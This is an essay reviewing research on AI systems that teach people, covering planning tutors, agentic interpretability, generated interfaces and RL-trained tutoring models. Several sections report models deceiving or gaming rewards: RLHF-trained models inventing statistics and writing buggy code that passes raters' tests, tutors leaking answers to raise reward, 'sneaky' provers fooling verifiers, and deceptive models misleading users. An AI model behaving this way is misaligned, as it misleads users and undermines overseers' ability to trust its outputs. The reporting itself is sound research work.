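A Go program rates a move but not the thinking that led to it. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built an automatic tutor that gave feedback on the thinking. Participants moved a spider three steps through a web, collecting a reward or paying a penalty at each step. The amounts were hidden, but participants could reveal any of them by clicking on it for $1, and these clicks made their planning visible.

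People could win or lose at most $4 on the first step, $8 on the second and $48 on the third. The researchers computed the best strategy exactly. It is to look at the possible final positions first and, on finding a $48 reward, to stop looking and go there. Many people instead begin with the nearest positions, where little is at stake.

To give feedback, the tutor needs a value for every possible click. Let *Q*(*b*, *c*) be the amount a person can expect to end up with, after costs, if they have uncovered information *b*, make click *c* next and then plan perfectly. The tutor calculates

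loss = (highest *Q* of any available option) − (*Q* of the person's click)

If the best click is worth $30 and the person's click is worth $27, the loss is $3. The tutor converted the loss into a waiting time and highlighted the clicks that would have been better. It treated moving the spider too early or clicking for too long in the same way.

Two other groups practised without this tutor. One received feedback on its moves, such as "You should have gone left", and the other received none. Everyone then took a test without feedback. On the scale below, 0 is the expected score of a random path and 100 is the expected score of the best known strategy.

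| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step task, straight after practice | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step task, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Each row comes from a separate experiment, so the higher score after a day does not mean people improved overnight. But the tutor's advantage lasted a day and carried over to a longer problem with a different story and different rewards. In the first three tests, people who got feedback on their moves did no better than people who got none. The feedback showed them which way to go in one web, which did not help them in the next.

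The road trip was a harder test of transfer. Participants searched for hotel prices along a route that had to end in a city with an airport. Prices varied most in the airport cities, so it again made sense to check the end of the route first. People taught by the tutor did so in 46% of trials, compared with 39% in the other two groups. They scored higher than people who had received feedback on their moves, but the difference was not statistically significant.

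The tutor taught a strategy that many people can find on their own. About two thirds of the participants without feedback looked at a final position first, compared with 98% of the tutor's pupils. In a version where all steps mattered equally and the best strategy was complicated, the tutor still raised scores from 59.0 to 77.2. But only 16.8% of its pupils' plans resembled the best strategy, so most of the improvement came from something simpler.

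Callaway and colleagues also tested the two parts of the feedback separately and together. People who got both the waiting time and the highlighted clicks scored 87.5, compared with 75.8 for people without feedback. Those who got only the waiting time scored 77.7 and those who got only the highlighted clicks scored 71.8, neither reliably different from the score without feedback. Showing people the right step helped only when they also had to wait after a wrong one.

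### Written advice from a model

Advice in words can warn a learner about a danger before they meet it. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) tested such advice in ten simple video games. Players saw only coloured squares and had to discover the rules, such as which colours were deadly and what counted as winning. The researchers' model also learned by playing. It kept 20 candidate sets of rules, written as short programs, and favoured those that best predicted what happened. A language model then turned the best candidate into advice for the next player.

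The researchers split 120 participants into three equal groups. One group learned only by playing. The other two also read advice, one from an earlier human player and one from the model. The researchers scored learning by the normalised area under the learning curve, which is the share of a game's four levels a player has completed after each life, averaged across lives. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

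Suppose a player with four lives has completed 0, 1, 2 and 4 levels by the end of each life. As shares of the four levels, these are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.44. A player who is one life ahead, with 1, 2, 4 and 4 levels, scores 0.69. The score is therefore higher when a player completes more levels or completes them sooner.

Advice from the model raised people's scores by 0.15, and advice from other people raised them by 0.12. On a curve covering ten lives, a gain of 0.15 is equivalent to completing every level one and a half lives earlier. The difference could be due to chance, so the model's advice helped about as much as an ordinary player's.

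Advice helped most where a rule was hard to discover but easy to state. It did little for people in games that depended on fast reactions, since reading about a movement does not give someone practice at making it. About 11% of the human messages contained errors, and wrong advice did harm. One player who had read that a harmless green block was dangerous avoided it completely for the first three attempts. Other players touched such blocks about five times in the same period, which gave them a chance to learn that the blocks were harmless.

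Participants could reread the advice while playing, and nobody tested them later without it. The gain therefore shows that advice helps people learn the game it describes faster, but it is not yet evidence of knowledge transfer.

### Why a better strategy can fade

A strategy that one person learns from a machine may disappear when others learn from that person. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) tested this with chains of eight players. Each player chose eight moves through a network of six points, and each move could lose up to 100 points or gain up to 140. People tend to stop considering a path once it involves a large loss, even if bigger rewards lie beyond it. In half of the networks, this habit was a disadvantage. Before choosing, each player watched a 15-second animation of the previous player's path through the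 same network.

In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm. The researchers had tuned it to play about as well as a person overall but to accept large losses readily. On the networks where the human habit lowered scores, the next person scored about 31 points more than players in comparable positions with no algorithm before them. The person after that had an advantage of about 13 points, which could be due to chance. Later players had no advantage.

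At equal scores, people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from another person. They did not know which they were watching, so distrust of machines cannot explain the difference. They also copied other people's paths less when the paths contained large losses. Each player seems to have shifted the solution back towards what felt natural, and these changes add up. If each player keeps an unfamiliar step with 70% probability, only 24% of those steps remain after four players.

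*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment with a better outcome. It again used networks where early losses led to larger rewards. The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players, and put three trained machine players into the first generation of half of them. In nine of these 15 populations, people were still using the machines' strategy in the last generation, while in the other six it died out before then. Only one of the 15 populations without machines found the strategy.

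This experiment differed from the 2022 one in several ways. Players now saw the scores of five people or machines from the previous generation and chose whom to learn from, and 87% chose the highest scorer. For each of four networks, they watched a solution, repeated it move by move, and then tried the network themselves. The strategy was also one general rule, to accept a few losses early on, instead of a new path for every network. Because these changes were made together, the two experiments cannot show which one made the strategy persist.

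Many players seem to have understood the rule, since every network was new to them and about 30% to 50% of each generation after the machines wrote about deliberately accepting losses. But the strategy was still fading on average. The advantage over populations without machines fell from about 405 points in the first of these generations to 229 in the fourth.

The researchers' pilot experiments show that the range of conditions in which people benefit from a machine's strategies can be narrow. People found simple strategies on their own, so the machines had nothing to add. Strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard to learn and pass on. In simulations, good strategies also died out when luck affected scores so much that agents could not tell who was playing well. Luck often makes skill hard to judge outside games too, for example when a doctor sees only a few patients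 with a rare disease.

### Choosing examples, feedback or reasons

Examples can be enough if the idea is easy to carry out and learners can see that it works. The players who learned to accept early losses saw a few demonstrations, tried the strategy at once and watched their scores rise. A teacher who relies on examples should vary them, as in the grandmasters' puzzles, so that the learner cannot succeed by repeating one answer. The learner should then teach someone else or return to the task later, because the old habit may come back.

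Learners need feedback when examples don't show the step that matters. Someone watching the spider would see where it went, but not which positions the player had checked first, so the feedback should address those checks. Giving this feedback is hard because the teacher has to observe the learner's thinking and know the best next step at every point. Callaway and colleagues could do both because their task was small. In medicine or science, a teacher may have to ask learners what they would check next and have an expert judge the answer.

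People need to know the reasons for a strategy to decide whether it applies. In a follow-up experiment, Callaway and colleagues' participants hadn't learned when to use the tutor's strategy, and kept using it in a new setting where it was no longer especially useful. Reasons also let learners question bad advice. A player who reads that green is dangerous because the adviser lost a life just after touching it can suspect a coincidence, but would have no way to judge the warning without that reason.

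The case for explaining a strategy to learners has the least direct evidence. None of these experiments taught the same strategy with and without an explanation and then tested people on cases where it should fail. Callaway and colleagues propose adding explanations to their tutor for more complex problems. Until someone runs that experiment, teachers can include a few cases where the machine's strategy is a mistake and ask learners what makes those cases different.

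## Teaching through conversation

A Go program shows every player the same winning chances, whatever the player already understands. A language model can ask learners what they were thinking and fit the next explanation to the answer. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using this ability to help people understand AI models and learn what the models know. Their definition of agentic interpretability has three parts:

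- The model takes the initiative. It offers clarifications that nobody requested, suggests what to explore next, and changes its approach when the user seems lost.
- The explanation takes many turns, so each side can correct misunderstandings.
- Each side builds a mental model of the other. The AI keeps track of what the user knows and gets wrong, and the user forms a better picture of how the AI behaves.

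The AI's picture of the user can be implicit, as when it explains a term because the user said earlier they had never heard of gravitational waves. It can also be an explicit record of what the user does and doesn't understand. Without either, the AI has to guess what the user needs or explain everything at length. Someone who wanted just enough string theory for casual conversation would have to repeat that in every message.

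Chatbots already hold conversations over many turns and use what the user said earlier. Kim and colleagues want a model that also tries to teach, which may require training that rewards teaching. They value the user's understanding for its own sake, whereas most interpretability research treats explanations as a means to something else, such as fixing a fault.

### A lesson with a chess tutor

In one of the paper's examples, a language-model version of AlphaZero teaches a new concept, "super_chess_37", to a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The paper offers proposals and no experiment, so the session below is only an illustration, with an invented player and the AlphaZero position in which White's bishop provokes a pawn move.

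1. The tutor looks for the player's limit. It asks for a move, and the player puts the bishop directly on e3. The tutor then jumps ahead to the queen sacrifice and asks whether it works with Black's pawn on h6, and then with the pawn on h7. The player gets both right, so they can judge the sacrifice but did not think of preparing it.
2. The tutor introduces the concept. It shows the bishop going to g5 first and retreating to e3 once the pawn has advanced. It calls this super_chess_37 and describes it as changing a detail of the opponent's position because a later plan depends on it.
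3. The tutor sets a puzzle. In a new position, a similar provocation prepares a different sacrifice, and the player finds it.
4. The tutor revises its picture of the player. Its next puzzle looks similar, but here the pawn move would help Black. The player provokes it anyway, so they recognise the manoeuvre but not the conditions for it. The tutor switches to pairs of positions that differ only in whether the pawn move helps.

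The player can interrupt at any point to ask why Black doesn't ignore the bishop. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study couldn't ask such questions, because they studied a fixed set of solutions without explanations.

The tutor's description in step 2 is the weakest part of the lesson. Schut and colleagues could not easily say what two puzzles for this concept had in common, so the description may convey a simpler idea than the one AlphaZero uses. A chess engine could not check it, as it could the moves in every puzzle. Kim and colleagues suggest neologisms as a partial remedy, since a new word lets the two sides discuss a concept before anyone has defined it.

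### Conversation and inspection

Kim and colleagues use the term "inspective" for methods, such as probes, that examine a model's internal parts. Some of these methods are meant to give a complete account of a mechanism, so that researchers can reliably detect behaviour such as deception. A conversation covers only what the user and the model happen to discuss, so it can miss important behaviour.

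Inspection also produces results that others can examine, such as a heat map or a list of influential training examples, whereas a conversation produces a transcript shaped by one person's questions. A probe reads activations whether or not the model is honest, but a conversation depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend inspection for high-stakes safety work and conversation for teaching people what models know.

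Researchers can also combine conversation with direct examination of a model. Kim and colleagues propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers would switch off or amplify parts of a network while asking the model to explain what changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler combination. Users still have to think of a question about a model, but a chat assistant then selects an inspection tool and returns an interactive chart with an explanation.

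*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that shows why that can be a problem. Thirteen philosophy graduate students learned to use the logit lens, a tool that translates the activations at each layer into the words they come closest to. One student tested for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The model ranked "steward" highly in its middle layers before settling on "co", presumably for "copilot". The student did not know how to draw a conclusion about the model from this one example. Others also found suggestive behaviour but struggled to design an experiment to test it. A model that took the initiative could propose the next experiment, although nobody tried this in the workshop.

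### Deception and self-knowledge

A deceptive model could mislead the user in conversation, using what it knows about them to choose a lie they would believe. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit such a model. In 2025 they judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and argued that people should use this period to catch up. This argument is weaker if models become less cooperative or better at hiding deception.

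Kim and colleagues also argue that a deceptive model would find it hard to stay consistent through a long, probing conversation, especially if researchers were altering its activations during it. But honest models can contradict themselves too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often cannot explain their own behavior, just as native speakers can form correct sentences without being able to state the grammatical rules. A contradiction would therefore be a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence of deception.

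For models that are honest but have poor self-knowledge, Kim and colleagues propose joint discovery. The user asks what the model would answer if the input were slightly different, and the user and model work out a rule from the results. This is better than asking the model for its reasons, because anyone can run the changed input and see what the model answers.

### Records, repeatability and evaluation

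If every explanation is a private conversation, researchers have no shared record to examine and argue about. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model finish by writing a summary, like meeting notes, that people could check and improve. These notes would show what the lesson was meant to teach, but not whether the user learned it. In the chess lesson, the puzzles and the player's answers would be a more useful record.

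Results will also vary from user to user. Even experts who trained together prefer different kinds of explanation, and small changes in wording can alter a model's replies. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the same concern, because an interpretation that depends on how a conversation goes is hard to reproduce.

The user's replies determine what the model explains next, so the user is part of the method being evaluated. Kim and colleagues call this problem "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Giving every user the same transcript would avoid this, but it would also remove the adaptation that researchers want to study.

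Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development to get quick, cheap feedback. But these stand-ins might reward explanations that only machines can follow, a risk illustrated by machine-only synonyms such as "lack".

For the final test with people, they define a concept as a function *f* that gives each input *x* a value *c* = *f*(*x*). The value might be whether the model would refuse a request, or whether a chess position contains concept 23. After the conversation, the person sees new inputs and predicts the value, and researchers count how often

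*ĉ* = *f*(*x*)

where *ĉ* is the person's prediction. If someone predicts 11 of 20 refusals correctly before the conversation and 16 of 20 similar ones afterwards, their accuracy has risen from 55% to 80%. When nobody can obtain *f*(*x*) directly, researchers can measure performance on a task that uses the concept, such as whether a chess player's Elo rating rises. Users may also want to improve the model rather than learn from it, and the test is then whether the changed model does better by their own standard.

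Variation between users makes single conversations hard to compare, but researchers could still run a randomised trial. They could give half the learners a tutor that remembers them and the other half the same tutor with another learner's history, then compare average scores on one test. This would show whether the tutor's model of the learner matters, the part of the definition that most needs evidence.

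### Would it help people keep their influence?

A forum post announcing *Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) presents the paper's approach as a strategy against gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to AI systems. One reader objected that this threat comes from incentives, since people may understand exactly what is happening and still hand over decisions to gain an advantage. A reply conceded that the approach is not a full answer, but argued that it helps by narrowing the gap between the work AI agents do and the work a person understands. The objection is a good one, because understanding helps people make decisions only if they still have the power to make them.

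In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors argued more modestly that asking a model what it was doing is the obvious first step in studying its behaviour, and that careful prompting often solves the problem without more complicated tools. The author wanted rigorous research on when this works, but also worried that models with a better grasp of human psychology could become better at deceiving people. For that reason, the author would hesitate to make such techniques standard practice until there are better solutions to deception.

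### Interaction models

In the chess lesson, the tutor learns about the player only from the player's answers. A human tutor would also notice a frown or a hand moving towards the wrong piece. *Interaction Models* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a system meant to pick up such signals. Most commercial models wait until the user has finished, then take in nothing new until their own reply is complete or the user interrupts. The company's model works in micro-turns of 200 milliseconds, alternating between taking in a slice of audio, video and text and producing a slice of output. It therefore has 100 chances to notice a confused look during a 20-second explanation.

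A model that has to respond five times a second cannot stop for long reasoning, so a separate background model does the slower work and the interaction model brings the results into the conversation. The preview version of the interaction model has 276 billion parameters, with 12 billion active at a time, because the company's larger models are still too slow for real-time use. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (2026) describes the same pairing, developed independently.

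Thinking Machines Lab claims that taking turns limits how much of a person's knowledge and judgement can reach a model, and how much of the model's work people can understand. It compares turn-taking to settling a crucial disagreement by email instead of in person. It also cites research suggesting that people communicate better when they share their surroundings, hear each other without delay, and can speak and listen at the same time.

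The claim about understanding is plausible but untested. The company's benchmarks measured timing, delay, accuracy and response quality, but not whether people understood more. Faster exchange may not always help learners. Callaway and colleagues' planning tutor depended on a delay after each mistake, and learners can reread text at their own pace.

If the background model solves a problem and the interaction model explains the solution, the learner is talking to a model that did not produce it. The explanation could be clear but wrong about how the background model reached its answer.

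Later work has focused on conversational skill. *DuplexAct* (October 2026), a benchmark, tests spoken-language models on eight actions, including taking a turn, interrupting, waiting and repairing a breakdown in the conversation. A tutor needs these skills, for example to tell whether a pupil is thinking or wants help, but a model with perfect timing could still explain badly.

Thinking Machines Lab treats explanation as an open problem. Its *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* offers $100,000 grants for research on topics that include how AI systems can explain their work "so that people understand it".

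### Generated interfaces as explanations

That topic in the grants call concerns generated interfaces. A model writes a small program instead of paragraphs, such as a simulation or a diagram with sliders, and the user can experiment with it. Anthropic and Google added interactive visuals to their chatbots in March and April 2026, and OpenAI announced "Intelligent UI" in October, according to launch announcements cited in *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (2026).

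Developers have mostly tested whether people like these interfaces or finish tasks faster with them. In Google's *Generative UI* (2026), raters strongly preferred custom pages to ordinary chatbot replies. The system takes about a minute to build each page. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), six reviewers needed an average of 1.2 rounds of interaction with generated interfaces, compared with 3.4 with text containing the same information. Fewer rounds are better for completing a task, but a tutor may need the extra rounds because each answer reveals something about the pupil.

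Wang, Wang and Wen (2026), in *Evaluating Interactivity*, tried to automate the assessment of generated teaching materials. They represent each interactive explanation as a set of states and the user actions that lead from one state to another, then compare it with an ideal version. One part of the score compares the number of states:

*S* = 1 − |*n*₁ − *n*₂| / max(*n*₁, *n*₂)

An explanation with 6 states scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 against an ideal with 8. Other parts of the score compare the possible actions and the meaning of the labels. On a balanced sample, the total score correlated at 0.58 with ratings of teaching quality. On a second sample, called "biased" in the paper, the correlation was only 0.13. The raters had computer science training and judged how well the material would teach, so even the higher correlation does not show that people would learn from it.

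In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people could check an LLM's reasoning using a generated interface. They gave 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw all ten in one format, decided whether each solution was correct, and pointed out the wrong step if it was not. The interactive formats added colour-coded quantities, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps.

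| Format | Correct verdicts | Found the wrong step | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90% for judging whether solutions were correct, more than any group did. Finding the wrong step is therefore the better measure, and the graph's advantage over plain text was largest there. The differences in time could be due to chance. The interactive formats changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of interaction from that of the colours or the summary. The students already knew the mathematics. The results show that a good interface helps people check a model's reasoning while they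 are using it, but the study did not test whether they learned anything.

Checking in this way could still help with the human-AI knowledge gap, because people have to follow a model's argument before they can learn from it. In *Explorable Proofs* (2026), readers could try out examples at each step of a mathematical proof. They answered comprehension questions more accurately and in more detail than readers who had a chatbot. They opened an average of 10.8 examples, while the chatbot group asked an average of 2.8 questions. The paper suggests that being able to switch quickly between examples helped significantly, but that the interface's novelty may also have made people more engaged.

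*Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025) comes closer to measuring lasting learning. Google's Learn Your Way system used Gemini to turn a textbook chapter into interactive materials. In a randomised trial, students who used it scored higher than those with an ordinary digital reader on both an immediate test and a later retention test (*p* = 0.03 for each). The system included quizzes, which can improve memory on their own, and the trial did not separate their effect from that of the generated explanations.

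Two pilots are too small to add much evidence. In *VIS-Ground* (2026), seven people gained 47.9 percentage points from interactive videos and 32.1 from non-interactive ones. In *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction* (2026), eight people scored 80.0% on a quiz about proofs after interactive help from a chatbot and 77.5% after the non-interactive version.

### Feeling informed and being informed

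Many evaluations simply ask users whether they understood. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 people saw charts that explain a model's decisions, with and without a language model's written explanation. On five-point scales, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the system by 0.26. People with the least experience of such charts gained most. The experiment did not test what people had understood. Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and a clear explanation of a bad model could raise trust too.

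Lincroft and colleagues measured ratings and knowledge. After the workshop, they built PatchLens, a website that lets people without a technical background use the logit lens. Users can also move activations from one prompt to another to see whether the model's answer changes. The researchers randomly assigned people to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an established interactive guide to how language models are built, and analysed results from 61 people.

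| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Own rating of understanding (out of 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 57% | 67% |

PatchLens users experimented far more than Transformer Explainer users and found the session less mentally demanding, but on average they answered 1.22 fewer of the 13 test questions correctly. This difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. About a quarter of the difference came from one question that used a term only Transformer Explainer taught. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the study cannot show how much either group learned.

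Within each group, people who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher on the test, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. But the two groups' average ratings were almost the same and slightly favoured PatchLens, while the test scores favoured Transformer Explainer, so a developer who had only the ratings could have picked the tool that taught less.

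## Training a model to teach instead of answer

Developers make most chatbots helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they prefer, and training shifts the chatbot towards replies with high predicted scores. This works against teaching because raters judge a reply by how much it helps straight away. When a tutor asks "What have you tried so far?", the user gets no immediate help, and the benefit may come several turns later. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) adds that models first learn from text in which answers very often directly follow questions.

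Education researchers have long studied how much help a tutor should give. A student who gets too little stays stuck, and one who gets too much learns nothing because the tutor has done the work. Developers training a model to tutor need to base its reward on what the student can do afterwards.

### When approval rewards persuasion

Training on approval may also teach a model to sound right when it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a second task, they had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

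| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests standing in for a rater | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate than before. The trained model invented statistics that raters found convincing, and its faulty programs passed the tests that raters wrote for them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model's mistakes misled people far less often.

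Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the story experiments, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. The original study's first author told them that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in earlier work had not been able to read all of it either.

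The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which raters can usually see the relevant material. They are better evidence about cases where the judge cannot check an answer, such as when someone rates a model's explanation of something no person knows. The comparison with that case is still imperfect, because the model in the 2024 work usually lacked the information too and had no true explanation to offer.

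### TutorRL and the price of telling

One alternative is to reward a tutor for the student's success. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, using a method now known as TutorRL. Their tutor was a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the student was another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they left unchanged. They used maths problems that the student solved alone between 1% and 60% of the time.

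After each conversation, the student tries the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in view. Judge models also decide whether the tutor was helpful and avoided giving away the solution. The reward is

*r* = *r*_sol + (*r*_ped − 1) · λ

Here *r*_sol is the share of the student's attempts that are correct, and *r*_ped is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 otherwise. A rejected conversation therefore loses λ, a penalty the developer chooses.

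The student can read the tutor's messages during the test, so the tutor can raise *r*_sol most easily by stating the answer. Suppose this makes the student correct 95% of the time, while good hints make the student correct 50% of the time. With a penalty of λ = 0.5 for stating the answer, telling earns 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and hinting earns 0.50, so hinting scores higher. On a harder problem where hints make the student correct only 40% of the time, telling scores higher, so the right penalty depends on the problem and the student.

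| λ | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The tutor looks most successful without a penalty, but the student may just be repeating the answer it was given. Leak rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them, so rates from different studies are not comparable. Before any tutor training, Qwen2.5-7B gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations in this study, but in 93% when Macina and colleagues tested it with a different judge and longer conversations.

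### EDUARDO's test on a new problem

Macina and colleagues changed the test so that telling would no longer raise the score. Their method, EDUARDO, uses 8,671 pairs of maths problems. The second problem in each pair needs the same method as the first but has different numbers or a different story, which makes it a near-transfer test. Training on one pair works as follows:

1. The student, again an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B, attempts the second problem 16 times without help.
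2. The tutor and student discuss the first problem for up to 22 turns. The tutor sees neither the official solution nor the second problem.
3. The software replaces each of the tutor's messages with a placeholder such as "(hidden)" and keeps the student's own messages.
4. The student attempts the second problem another 16 times, with only this edited conversation to refer to.
5. A judge model applies two pass-or-fail gates. Everything the tutor stated must be correct, and the tutor must not have handed over the solution or left only a trivial step. A conversation that fails either gate gets a fixed penalty, whatever the student scored.

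Hiding the tutor's messages is like letting a pupil take their own notes into an exam but not the teacher's. The restriction matters because this student has no lasting memory, so anything it has "learned" has to be in the text it is given.

The reward for a conversation that passes both gates is based on the learning gain. If *p*_pre is the share of correct attempts before the conversation and *p*_post the share afterwards, then

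learning gain = (*p*_post − *p*_pre) / (1 − *p*_pre)

A student whose score rises from 0.25 to 0.70 has gained 0.45 out of a possible 0.75, so the learning gain is 0.6. A student who goes from 0.75 to 0.90 has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.25, which is also 0.6. The tutor therefore gets as much credit for helping a strong student as for helping a weak one. If the score falls, EDUARDO uses the plain difference, so a drop from 0.75 to 0.60 counts as −0.15.

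The division also magnifies the effect of luck. One extra correct attempt out of 16 raises the gain by 0.08 for a student who started at 0.25, and by 0.25 for one who started at 0.75. EDUARDO limits this effect by leaving out problems that the student almost always or almost never solves. It also reduces the reward for long-winded conversations.

### What the tutors learned

Macina and colleagues trained tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters. The largest raised the simulated learning gain on new problems from 0.22 to 0.29. It gave away the solution in 9% of conversations, as often as before training. The three smaller tutors still gave it away in 25% to 32% of conversations.

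The researchers also stopped recorded lessons halfway and had each model write the tutor's next message. An automatic scorer rated the largest tutor's message above the human teacher's in 89.2% of cases, compared with 82.4% before training and 74.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a second set of lessons, training lowered the figure from 84.3% to 82.3%.

The change in the tutor's behavior is clearer. This table shows how often the largest tutor used four kinds of move in simulated lessons with a student it had not trained on.

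| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |

The gates explain the fall in the last two rows. But the reward has no term for justification, and the tutor could have used analogies or smaller steps instead. Asking for reasons probably raised the reward because it makes the student write down reasoning that carries over to the test.

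A good prompt can achieve some of this without training. When Macina and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a prompt describing the benchmark judge's criteria, its score for rigour rose from 0.48 to 0.92. The EDUARDO tutor scored 0.67 with the same prompt. The comparison favours models that are good at following a marking scheme, but prompting is still a sensible first step for someone who needs a tutor and has access to a strong model.

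### Why the gates are still needed

EDUARDO's test was supposed to make it useless for the tutor to give the answer. Macina and colleagues checked whether the test was enough by training versions of the smallest tutor with one part of the method missing.

| Version | Simulated learning gain | Gave away the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
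| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's messages visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, yet the student's gain was almost the same, at about 0.24, whether it worked out the answer or copied it. Copying probably still helps on the test because the software hides only the tutor's messages, so a student that has repeated a dictated method in its own words still has the method when the test begins.

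Reinforcement learning changes a model's habit only if another behaviour gets more reward. The models already tended to give answers, and under this test answering got the same reward as teaching, so training did not remove the habit. The gates made answering get less reward than teaching. Because giving answers no longer raised the gain, the developers did not have to balance the penalty against the gain, which TutorRL requires, and one setting worked for models of every size.

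The apparent improvement to 13% in the last row is unreliable because 40% of that version's conversations broke off early. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once and at one size, so the smaller differences may not recur. The main lesson is that people judging a tutor can't use a simulated learning gain to distinguish teaching from dictating answers.

Training also eliminated support fading in the largest tutor. Good teachers fade support by gradually withdrawing help until the learner works alone, for example by setting a problem to solve independently. Each training conversation covers one problem and ends with one test, so independent work uses up the tutor's turns, while the benefit would come on later problems that are not included in the reward. A reward that covered a series of problems, with less help on each, might restore support fading, but Macina and colleagues did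 not try one.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also reward a model for solutions that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, OpenAI researchers Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this property legibility. They first trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

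Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game in which a large model, the prover, writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. The researchers tell the prover to be either "helpful", writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or "sneaky", writing wrong ones that convince it. After each round, they train a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

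In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how convincing the verifier finds a solution compared with others for the same problem. If a helpful solution scores 0.8 above average, it gets a reward of 0.8 when correct and −0.8 when wrong. A sneaky solution gets the reverse. Any solution that scores below average gets −1 in either role, so even a correct solution is penalized if the verifier cannot follow the argument.

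Over the rounds of training, the verifiers became harder to fool. Unlike the raters in ordinary RLHF, they learn from the true answers and from deliberate attempts to deceive them. Over the same rounds, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions. They also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones, although that result comes from a pilot with design flaws.

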